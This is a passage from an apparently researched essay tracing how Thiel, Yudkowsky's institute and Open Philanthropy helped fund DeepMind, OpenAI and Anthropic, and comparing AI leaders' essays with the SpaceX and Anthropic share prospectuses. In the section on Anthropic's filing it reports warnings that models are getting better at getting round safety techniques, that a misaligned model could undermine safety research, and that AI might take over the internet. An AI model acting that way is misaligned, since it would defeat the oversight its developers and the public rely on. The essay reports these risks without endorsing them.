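4. So the only bet worth making is on that company, or on something that would rise with it, such as property in San Francisco.

An investor can be terrified of AI and still have a financial reason to buy shares in an AI company. Suppose she thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of transforming the world for the better, a 30 per cent chance of destroying it and a 60 per cent chance of having little effect. A share that returns $50 for every dollar invested in the first case, and nothing in the others, returns $5 per dollar on average (0.10 × 50). If she raises the chance of destruction to 60 per cent and cuts the chance of little effect to 30, the average return is still $5, because the share pays out only in the good outcome, which remains 10 per cent likely.

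This is sound advice for someone whose money won't affect the outcome, but much less sound for an early backer of an AI laboratory. The backer's money might change the odds, and if it makes disaster more likely, everyone else shares the loss.

Thiel published similar reasoning in 2008 in a Hoover Institution essay, *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*. He wrote that betting directly on catastrophe leads at best to "money-losing investment schemes", so it might be worth asking which industries would do surprisingly well if the world stayed intact. He thought the long economic boom was either no bubble at all or "the final and greatest bubble in history". Drexler's old institute, Foresight, published excerpts in *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization*. Foresight particularly liked his advice that investors return to "hard and important problems", and proposed nanotechnology as one.

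At the 2009 conference he made a bolder version of this argument. He said that credit is a claim on future growth, so a society that has borrowed heavily must keep growing, and that global stability depends on a "Good Singularity". A New Atlantis reporter in the audience compared this to claiming at poker that a pair of threes should beat a flush because the player had already allocated his winnings to next month's rent. The comparison is fair, because a society's need for growth gives it a reason to look for growth but doesn't show that growth is coming.

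### The summits and Singularity University

These conferences were the Singularity Summits. The first took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006, and the institute held one every year until 2012. Pueyo credits Kurzweil and Thiel with starting them.

Speakers met potential donors and investors there. In 2009 Yudkowsky and Thiel sat on the same panel, and the moderator asked when the panellists had realised they wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel answered that he had wanted to be an entrepreneur since he was young, and that once he found out about the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

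Singularity University had larger corporate backers. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started it in 2008, and Pueyo lists its corporate founders as Genentech, Autodesk, Google, Cisco, Kauffman, Nokia and ePlanet Capital. Autodesk had earlier backed Drexler's institute. The university promoted AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology to start-ups and to established firms such as Coca-Cola. In December 2012 it bought the Singularity Summit and the Singularity brand from the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the next month.

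Pueyo interprets the university as an attempt to hasten the singularity. Its founders may well have hoped for that, but its programme encourages companies to adopt new technology rather than inventing it. Google's sponsorship doesn't show that Google planned its AI research around Kurzweil's ideas. Google hired him as a director of engineering in 2012, which is better evidence that somebody there took him seriously.

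### DeepMind finds an investor

The most important introduction happened around the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco. Two of the speakers were Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who had designed video games and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience, and Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. They were setting up a company in London, DeepMind, with Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI.

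According to the Millicosm blog's *Book Review*, which retells the story from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel, who invested. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours for the book, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow.

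Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else wanted to, according to another review of Mallaby's book, LessWrong's *Book review*. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre that he thought it "too mainstream" in 2012. His view makes a little more sense if he had noticed that neural networks had won a major image-recognition contest that autumn and that large companies were starting to want the people who built them.

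DeepMind, meanwhile, ran short of money. Hassabis was not keen to join Google, but he disliked spending time on fundraising. In 2014 he and his partners sold the company to Google for a reported £400 million.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, did not take part in DeepMind's first funding round, although popular accounts often name him as a second founding investor. When a writer stated online that Tallinn and Thiel had funded DeepMind, Tallinn called the sentence "moderately misleading". His fund invested in the second and third rounds, which may have helped DeepMind grow, but the company already had a backer and a staff by then. The fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, a stake worth some £4 million at the price Google reportedly paid. Tallinn also supported the Singularity Institute. In the winter of 2010–11 he and Edwin Evans matched donations to it up to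 $125,000, and MIRI credits him with $1,631,447 in all, including matching funds, which is almost the same as Thiel's total.

### Musk, Altman and OpenAI

Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind and came to fear what it might build. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Pueyo repeats a suspicion that Musk wanted to head off a public backlash that would make AI less profitable. This is a guess about Musk's motives, and his later conduct fits at least as well with real alarm about Google.

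Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, either shared the alarm or knew how to appeal to it. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google developed it first. Vinge had thought the singularity just as hard to stop, but Altman took this as a reason to start a laboratory. That December he, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges.

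Keach Hagey wrote *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, with his cooperation but not as an admirer. The book introduces Yudkowsky almost immediately, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. In a review quoted on W. W. Norton's page for *The Optimist*, the legal scholar Tim Wu concluded from the book that Altman had outwitted his patron, Elon Musk, by "leveraging Musk's paranoia into enormous sums of money".

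Altman's own account is simpler. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer suggested that Altman looked, in hindsight, like "an incredibly ambitious young man" getting into position to build a transformative technology. Altman answered that he had believed in AGI before OpenAI and still did. Both accounts could be right, since a founder may believe in a technology and also be very good at finding people who fear it. Wu's "enormous" is somewhat overstated, however. OpenAI later put Musk's donations at less than $45 million, far below the billion in the announcement.

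### The $30 million board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the grant at unusual length. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but the grant started a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other member.

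Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money it gave. It wanted close ties with a company that was trying to build very powerful AI, and thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fit that description. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on the risks. This reasoning leads donors to support a company because it is at the frontier.

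Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Tallinn had discussed the Singularity Institute at length in 2011, and Dario Amodei had joined their first phone call. In 2012 Karnofsky publicly criticized the institute as too speculative. Open Philanthropy has still given the institute, now called MIRI, $15,925,143, nearly ten times as much as Thiel gave.

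OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. The grant-maker noted that OpenAI had significant income from elsewhere. In a forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an anonymous commenter described Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not", and said it was a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. OpenAI was already more than a year old at the time, which supports the commenter's point. Still, the $30 million grant was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI says its non-profit raised from all donors.

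It is harder to tell what Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board achieved. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* quotes an interview in which he later described the seat as a way to help with governance "at a crucial early time". The commenter said that he had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but that influence on a board is very hard to establish. Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest, as his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to launch a competitor.

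The Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded the competitor, Anthropic, that year. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. In 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, invested $500 million. Of the three laboratories, Anthropic drew most heavily on people who had already spent years thinking about AI risk, although having friends and funders in common doesn't necessarily mean that they shared an ideology.

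### Thiel's complaint

Thiel was still on good terms with these circles in 2013, when he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit, as *Thiel on AI and racing with China* mentions. Ten years later he told the Oxford Union that the institute he had funded had lost its way. He remembered a "positive utopian" outlook around 2003. AI might be dangerous and people would have to work hard to make it friendly, but they wanted it soon. By 2015 its members no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and the whole thing had turned into an "escapist Burning Man camp". It had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite", he said, in the transcript given by *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). As proof he read out a post of April 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should aim to die "with slightly more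 dignity". (Yudkowsky had published it on April Fools' Day, but he did mean the pessimism.)

Thiel was right that the institute had changed, but not if he thought it had done so without warning. By 2003 at the latest, more than two years before Thiel's first matching drive, Yudkowsky worried that a superintelligence might not share human morals. Despair of solving the problem in time came later, and with it the demand to stop. "Luddite" is also a poor description of people who wanted a superintelligence but concluded that nobody knew how to build a safe one.

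The institute kept operating after Thiel's support ended. Its 2025 fundraiser was the best in its history and brought in about $3.4 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. That is a tiny fraction of what the AI companies raise.

### Would the laboratories have existed anyway?

Altman has made the strongest claim for the network's influence. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and might one day deserve a Nobel peace prize. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) omits the "might". Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted laboratories like OpenAI to stop, so his praise may be exaggerated. But his claim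 about DeepMind agrees with Mallaby's account, and he was in a position to know how OpenAI started.

The timing makes the claim more plausible. In 2010 hardly any investor would back a company that said it was building AGI, so an introduction to a willing one mattered more. Altman recalled in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* that even in 2015 people in the field "weren't allowed to say that" they were building AGI, because it seemed "impossibly crazy". He and his co-founders went back and forth for a year over whether to start OpenAI, and he has described the decision as close to a coin flip, so even a small influence could have decided it.

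However, the neural networks in all three laboratories' systems descend from academic research that began long before the Singularity Institute existed. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for work that "led to today's AI boom", according to Fortune's *Nobel win for Google DeepMind cofounder shows progress* (2024). Much of the remaining progress came from cheaper computing. Hinton and two students won the 2012 image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

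Google was also spending heavily on neural networks before it bought DeepMind. It started its own group, Google Brain, in 2011. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. One OpenAI scientist said he made "more progress in two weeks" with it than in the previous two years, according to Big Think. OpenAI's best-known products are based on this design, which neither Thiel nor Open Philanthropy funded.

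The network also tried to build AGI itself. After Flare, the institute helped to found OpenCog in 2008 under its director of research, Ben Goertzel, and Google paid for eleven interns in the first summer. OpenCog had believers, a plan and several years' head start on OpenAI, but it never came near AGI. Google Brain had no comparable mission to bring about the singularity, but it had deep learning and a great deal of computing power, and the whole industry used its results. The two projects differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the comparison suggests that conviction was of little use without the right method.

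The laboratories depended on the network to different degrees. DeepMind probably needed it to start in 2010 as a company openly aiming at AGI. Without Thiel, Hassabis might have found another investor, but he might also have started smaller or waited two or three years until neural networks became fashionable. By then Google or another large company could have hired him. Thiel's money seems to have been decisive for DeepMind's early start, but much less important for the research that Hassabis and Legg would eventually have done somewhere.

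OpenAI depended on the network less directly. Its founders had other sources of money, but they wanted a rival to Google largely because Google owned DeepMind. If DeepMind had never started, or had remained a small independent company, Altman's letter to Musk would have been much less persuasive. Anthropic is the hardest of the three to imagine without the network, because its founders came from OpenAI and many of its early investors from the movement concerned about AI risk.

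Large language models would probably have arrived without any of these companies, perhaps a few years later, because Google had the Transformer and an obvious use for it in search and translation. It is less clear that a company would have announced superintelligence as its goal or hired people to study its risks. If the network did make powerful AI arrive sooner, its members also left less time to solve the alignment problem, which many of them had come to regard as the main danger.

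## What do AI companies tell the public and investors about superintelligence?

Once OpenAI and Anthropic had products to sell, their leaders no longer needed introductions to the few investors who took AGI seriously, and they began to address a general audience. In the autumn of 2024 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each published an essay on his personal website about what AI would do for civilisation. In 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's xAI that February, prepared to sell shares to the public, and both had to describe the technology again, this time under securities law. The essays and the share offerings describe much the same future, but reading only one kind would give a one-sided picture of it.

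### Two essays from 2024

Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, is about a thousand words long and confident almost throughout. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October and is some ten times as long. Amodei hedges more and names five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, the need for data, the complexity of some problems, human constraints and the laws of physics. He still guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and he expects this to eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. These are old transhumanist hopes, though Amodei wants to avoid what he calls "sci-fi baggage", such as uploaded minds.

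*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compared the two essays using critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines how wording makes an arrangement of power seem natural. Barkett read each essay separately, then looked for what they shared. He argued that competing companies have good reason to sound different, so anything their leaders have in common may come from the companies' position rather than the men's personalities. He found four "rhetorical operations" in both essays.

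Barkett calls one pattern self-exemption, in which an author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous promises anyway. One of the four reasons Amodei gives for having said little about AI's benefits until then is that he dislikes hearing company leaders talk about the world after AGI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts cures for most diseases and an "eternal 1991", meaning a lasting worldwide victory for liberal democracy. Barkett thinks Amodei's self-awareness makes these promises more believable, but does not accuse him of bad faith.

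Barkett's term "teleological naturalization" means presenting AGI as the next step in history, when it is the result of decisions that people could have made differently. Altman describes history as moving from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an Intelligence Age, and says the path there is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", which leaves out who chose the method and who paid for it.

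In "qualified acknowledgment", an author admits a risk but immediately claims that a benefit outweighs it. For example, Altman writes that the coming age "will not be an entirely positive story" but that the upside is "tremendous".

Finally, "implicit indispensability" means that the author makes his company seem necessary to the good future without presenting it as a business. Neither man mentions revenue, investors or competitors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. He ends with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real". Barkett argues that "we" in such essays refers sometimes to humanity and sometimes to the company.

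Barkett studied two essays and has no evidence of how anyone reacted to them, so he treats them as attempts to establish a sociotechnical imaginary, not as proof that the public shares one. He also grants that imitation or shared market pressures may explain some of the resemblance between them.

The resemblance between Amodei and Altman is looser than Barkett suggests. Self-exemption fits Amodei very well but Altman badly. Barkett's only evidence for it in *The Intelligence Age* is the passage about the tremendous upside, where Altman admits risk but doesn't disown prophecy. The two men do share the other three operations, but this may not need a special explanation, because Amodei had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and both companies recruited from the same circle.

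Altman and Amodei may have inherited the habit of writing about superintelligence as inevitable, rather than adopted it because they run AI companies. Vernor Vinge didn't run an AI company, but in 1993 he was just as sure that the singularity would happen if it was possible.

### Do later statements follow the pattern?

Of the companies' messages about superintelligence, the claim that it is inevitable has lasted best. Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In a nearly pure example of qualified acknowledgment, he conceded that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but said the world would be getting richer so quickly that it could consider policies it had never been able to afford.

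Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal one. He said rivals wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, while Meta would give individuals control of it. Two of Barkett's four operations do not apply to this statement, because Zuckerberg named his company, criticised its competitors and presented the future as an open choice between these approaches.

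Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, is the best new example of a promoter who exempts his own project from his criticism. In November 2025 he rejected the idea of a race to AGI and said that Microsoft was not pursuing a vague, ethereal superintelligence. He then announced that it was working on a "humanist" superintelligence, which would always serve people. He admitted that nobody had a reassuring answer to how to keep such a system under control, and he didn't cite a benefit to dismiss the problem.

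In June 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that AGI could cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy, and that if all this happened people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". The physicist Gerard O'Neill also promoted space colonies in the 1970s.

Amodei's later writing is the hardest to fit into this pattern because it doesn't immediately offset AI's risks with a large benefit. His long essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers of powerful AI, and it counts AI companies among them. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his September 2026 warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He dropped much of his optimism but still treated powerful AI as inevitable,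 since he thought it unrealistic to stop the technology or slow it very much.

The idea of "implicit indispensability", that promoters suggest their companies are essential while saying little about them, has held up least well. By 2025 Altman was calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company", and Zuckerberg and Suleyman freely named their employers. The reticence in 2024 may have been a matter of taste, or it may have still felt strange to announce superintelligence as a corporate goal.

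### Why a prospectus reads differently

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of it is a prospectus, which describes the investment to buyers. Securities law requires a section on risk factors. Wang (2026), reporting for Reuters, explained that this section is meant to inform investors and also protects the company from later lawsuits. Buyers can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Lawyers therefore add warnings, because a buyer who loses money is more likely to sue over a missing warning than over one that was included.

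The law also affects what companies say before an offering. In June 2026 Anthropic announced in two short paragraphs that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The company said that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares, and that the announcement was not an offer to sell anything. The announcement was far shorter than the roughly ten thousand words Amodei had written about the cure of disease and the future of democracy.

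A company has to list risks when it offers shares, but not when it publishes an essay addressed to humanity. Its executives may hold the same views throughout but have different reasons to mention them, so the change of tone should not be read as an admission.

### SpaceX: the stars, with a caution about estimates

SpaceX includes its vision of the future in its prospectus, even though securities law regulates the document. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, states the company's mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". SpaceX expects space, communications and AI to converge and lead to "an age of abundance". It presents settlement of other planets as insurance against existential risk: "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." It also plans a mass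 driver on the Moon, as O'Neill did.

SpaceX says AI will speed up science and need a great deal of electricity. It argues that power grids on Earth cannot keep up, that only the Sun can supply enough energy, and that it should therefore put data centres in orbit. It expects to start as early as 2028. The company explicitly presents itself as indispensable, calling itself "the only company building the integrated hardware and software infrastructure of the future".

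In the same filing, SpaceX tells investors not to place undue reliance on its statements about the size of future markets. It put those markets at more than $28 trillion, according to Rubble Villager (2026), a commentator on the site ChainCatcher. Wang found a warning in an earlier version of the filing that orbital data centres and settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and might never make money. She thought this was far more cautious than Musk's public statements in the preceding weeks.

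SpaceX's accounts show that its AI business took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. SpaceX also spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings for AI, more than it spent on those for rockets and satellites combined. The satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, which paid for part of this. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that the company wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion, about 94 times its 2025 revenue. At that price, investors would be paying mostly for things SpaceX had not yet done.

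### Anthropic: extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic followed with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. The company explains on the cover that it is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people it affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

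According to Ortutay, 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing deal with risk factors. SpaceX's filing used 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. SpaceX also builds advanced AI and filed under the same law, so legal caution can't explain the whole difference between its filing and Anthropic's. Anthropic either had more risks to report or chose to describe them at greater length.

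Among the risks is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies do not usually warn prospective shareholders about human extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes several of the other warnings:

- Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and carry out more and more of its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
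- Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".
- The whole insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophe that AI causes.

Legally, a risk factor has to describe a risk to the investment. Anthropic therefore describes harmful independent action by AI systems and then notes that a serious incident, even one involving another company's model, could damage its business.

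Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's S-1 filing is about the dangers of AI. Mills called its disclosures the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. The warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for Amodei, who, as Nolan notes, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Investors can't tell from a statement that AI "could" pose an existential risk whether the chance is 0.1 per cent or 25 per cent.

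Superintelligence also appears as an opportunity, though in business language. Mowshowitz identifies the core of Anthropic's plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. I. J. Good described the same loop in 1965 as the start of an intelligence explosion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic also presents the loop as a risk factor, warning that AI which contributes to its own development could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

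Barkett wanted settings in which AI companies have to appear as businesses and be open about their interests. A prospectus is partly such a setting, because Anthropic has to list in its filing the customers, competitors and computing bills that Altman and Amodei left out of their essays. But the law makes companies answer to potential investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic says little about the risks to everybody else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The filing mentions the troubles of people who fear for their jobs or live beside new data centres mainly as something that might lead regulators to act.

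### Deep hype and venture capital

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why such large promises attract money. Ordinary hype is about a product and fades when the product disappoints, whereas deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now and it never clearly fails.

He argues that uncertainty keeps deep hype going, and he lists nine kinds. Four are about what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each leaves room for someone's hopes, so promoters can tell a health minister that AGI will cure cancer and a general that China may get it first.

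Promises of this kind suit venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies. Most of the companies they back return little, so a fund depends on a few enormous successes and can tolerate a very high chance of failure. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks venture capitalists speculate in four ways at once, by imagining new markets, funding companies that have no profits, betting on technology that does not exist, and claiming an ethical purpose, such as protecting humanity's future. He adds that investors encourage founders to overpromise. Vague promises bring in money, which pays for visible products such as chatbots, and those products make the promises easier to believe, which attracts more money.

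This describes the early years of the industry rather well. It also explains why companies have been slow to agree on what AGI means. (Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly settled on a financial benchmark, at least $100 billion in profits, which is precise but says nothing about intelligence.)

Parts of the theory are weaker. Some promises come with dates rather than referring to an undefined future. In 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave even odds of AGI by 2028, a forecast that can soon be checked. Altman's 2024 forecast that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away is less precise, but it still implies a rough range, since 2,000 days from his essay ends in 2030 and 5,000 days in 2038. Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that forecasts often shift with funding cycles, but he doesn't test this by comparing the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds.

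His claim that AGI is "not technically feasible" is the weakest part of his argument. The theory doesn't depend on it, since feasible technologies can attract hype too, and the claim has become less plausible now that AI models do a growing share of the research at a leading laboratory.

### What a percentage point of belief is worth

A hypothetical example shows why investors' beliefs matter so much to a company's price. Suppose investors think a company has a 2 per cent chance of building a superintelligence business worth $50 trillion and, for simplicity, that they ignore its other prospects.

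- At a 2 per cent chance, the expected value is 0.02 × $50 trillion = $1 trillion.
- At 3 per cent it is $1.5 trillion.
- Each percentage point of belief is therefore worth $500 billion.

No experiment or audit can establish whether the chance of something that has never happened, such as building superintelligence, is 2 per cent or 3 per cent. A persuasive essay might move an investor from one estimate to the other, and that change would be worth more to the company than anything it could do in an ordinary quarter. If a company earned $1 billion in a quarter and investors valued it at 25 times its annual profit, those earnings would support a price of $100 billion. If investors thought superintelligence would make the company worth $50 trillion, raising their estimate of its chance by a fifth of a percentage point would add the same amount.

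The expected date of superintelligence also affects a company's value, because investors pay less for money that comes later. If they discount the future at 10 per cent a year, a business worth $50 trillion in fifteen years is worth about $12 trillion today, and each percentage point of probability they assign to it is worth $120 billion. If they expect the same business in five years, it is worth $31 trillion today and each point is worth $310 billion. A founder who convinces them that superintelligence is ten years closer multiplies the company's value by 2.6, even if they think it is no more likely than before.

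A company can publish 93 pages of risks and still expect to sell its shares, partly because shares pay only if things go well, as Peter Thiel pointed out in 2007. A warning lowers the share price if it makes a good outcome seem less likely, but a warning that AI may be immensely powerful can raise it.

The example leaves out Anthropic's large revenue, however. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing, reports sales of $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the second quarter. Most of this revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use the models, so a company that buys Claude to write software is paying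 for what it can do now rather than betting on superintelligence.

At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, the figure SpaceX wanted for itself, Anthropic would be worth about 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It would be worth $1.8 trillion if sales reached $300 billion a year, the company kept 30 per cent as profit and investors paid 20 times profit. Sales would have to rise to about four and a half times the third-quarter rate. That is a very optimistic forecast for a software business, but it does not require anyone to believe in superintelligence.

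An investor therefore needed less belief in superintelligence to buy into Anthropic in 2026 than in 2023, when the company had sales of $41 million and the value of AGI was as uncertain as Belsunces Gonçalves describes. Belief still matters, because Anthropic has committed to spend heavily on computing. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion in commitments over the next eight to ten years, or $53 billion to $66 billion a year. That would take up most of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on substantial growth.

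Investors' expectations even distorted Anthropic's accounts. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which about $72 billion came from notes and similar instruments that holders could convert into shares. As investors valued the company more highly, these instruments rose in value, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

### Belief, salesmanship or authority?

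Promoters might write this way because they believe what they say, because it helps them raise money, or because it leads others to consult them about the future. More than one of these explanations could be true, but testing each one requires different evidence.

The best evidence that people sincerely believe their claims about AI is what they said before those claims could make them rich. Legg gave his 2028 date when DeepMind was a small start-up with no products, and Altman was writing to Musk about AI before OpenAI existed. More recently, Anthropic refused to give the American military permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. This suggests that Anthropic's leaders mean some of what they say, though it is better evidence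 of their commitment to their stated principles than of their belief in their forecasts.

If the statements are signals to investors, they should vary with the audience and the occasion, and to some extent they do. Musk was bolder in public than SpaceX was in its risk factors. Altman has written that AGI's effect on science "may surpass everything else", but he has also said that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round nine days after he published *The Intelligence Age*. The timing is only weak evidence of signalling, because AI companies raise money so often that nearly any essay will come out shortly before or after a deal. Signalling also doesn't easily explain Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI, unless investors take danger as a sign of power.

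Barkett accepts that the essays are partly signalling but thinks this explanation is incomplete, because it takes the company's interests as given and treats the essay as a tool for serving them. In his view, a chief executive who writes to humanity about its future also helps to create a new role, the authorised steward of that future, and then occupies it. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays were only salesmanship, but he argues that if they create authority, the public needs forums where outsiders can contest the companies' plans.

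Barkett's claim about authority would explain why the essays are about democracy and poor countries. Signalling does not explain this, since a note on revenue growth would interest investors more. But the claim depends on whether other people defer to the writers, and Barkett has studied only the writers. Anthropic's founders don't need essays to control their company, because a special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The essays might add influence over people who own no shares, such as legislators, journalists and voters, but a researcher cannot detect that influence by reading the essays closely.

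## Who sells human enhancement, and what has it delivered?

Several people who finance AI companies have also put money into changing the human body. Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which implants electrodes in the brain. Sam Altman co-founded a rival, Merge Labs, and put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a longevity company. Google set up another longevity company, Calico. Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, has backed both Neuralink and Nucleus, a company that ranks embryos by their genes. These companies' customers and volunteers so far are mostly patients, couples having fertility treatment and people who buy supplements. Nobody yet sells a product that makes healthy adults much cleverer or helps them live much longer.

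### Brain implants

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine. In *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first patient, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes the operation to implant one. A surgeon removes a circle of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. When the patient thinks about moving a cursor, software interprets the signals and moves it.

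That patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and operated a screen with a mouth-held stick. He received his implant in January 2024. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had rejected Neuralink's first application in 2022 over safety, according to Santhosh (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*. The company had 12 participants in September 2025, 21 in January 2026 and more than 30 by November 2026.

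Engineers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second. Someone who picks one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second communicates at 10 bits per second. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), a fan site's summary of Neuralink's figures. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32. Participants who imagine moving their fingers over a keyboard have typed 40 words a minute, and the company wants to reach 140, the speed of conversation.

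This is a wonderful result for someone who cannot move, but a healthy person would be having brain surgery to get something about as good as a computer mouse.

Neuralink reports that its device has caused no serious adverse events in its 21 participants, but with so few people, the true rate could still be as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that studies of such implants have small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up. Tu concluded that doctors should not treat any of the designs as generally safe.

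Merge Labs is at a much earlier stage. It raised $252 million in January 2026 from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game billionaire Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". OpenAI, which Altman runs, has therefore invested in a company he helped to start. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites an earlier report that he would not invest his own money.

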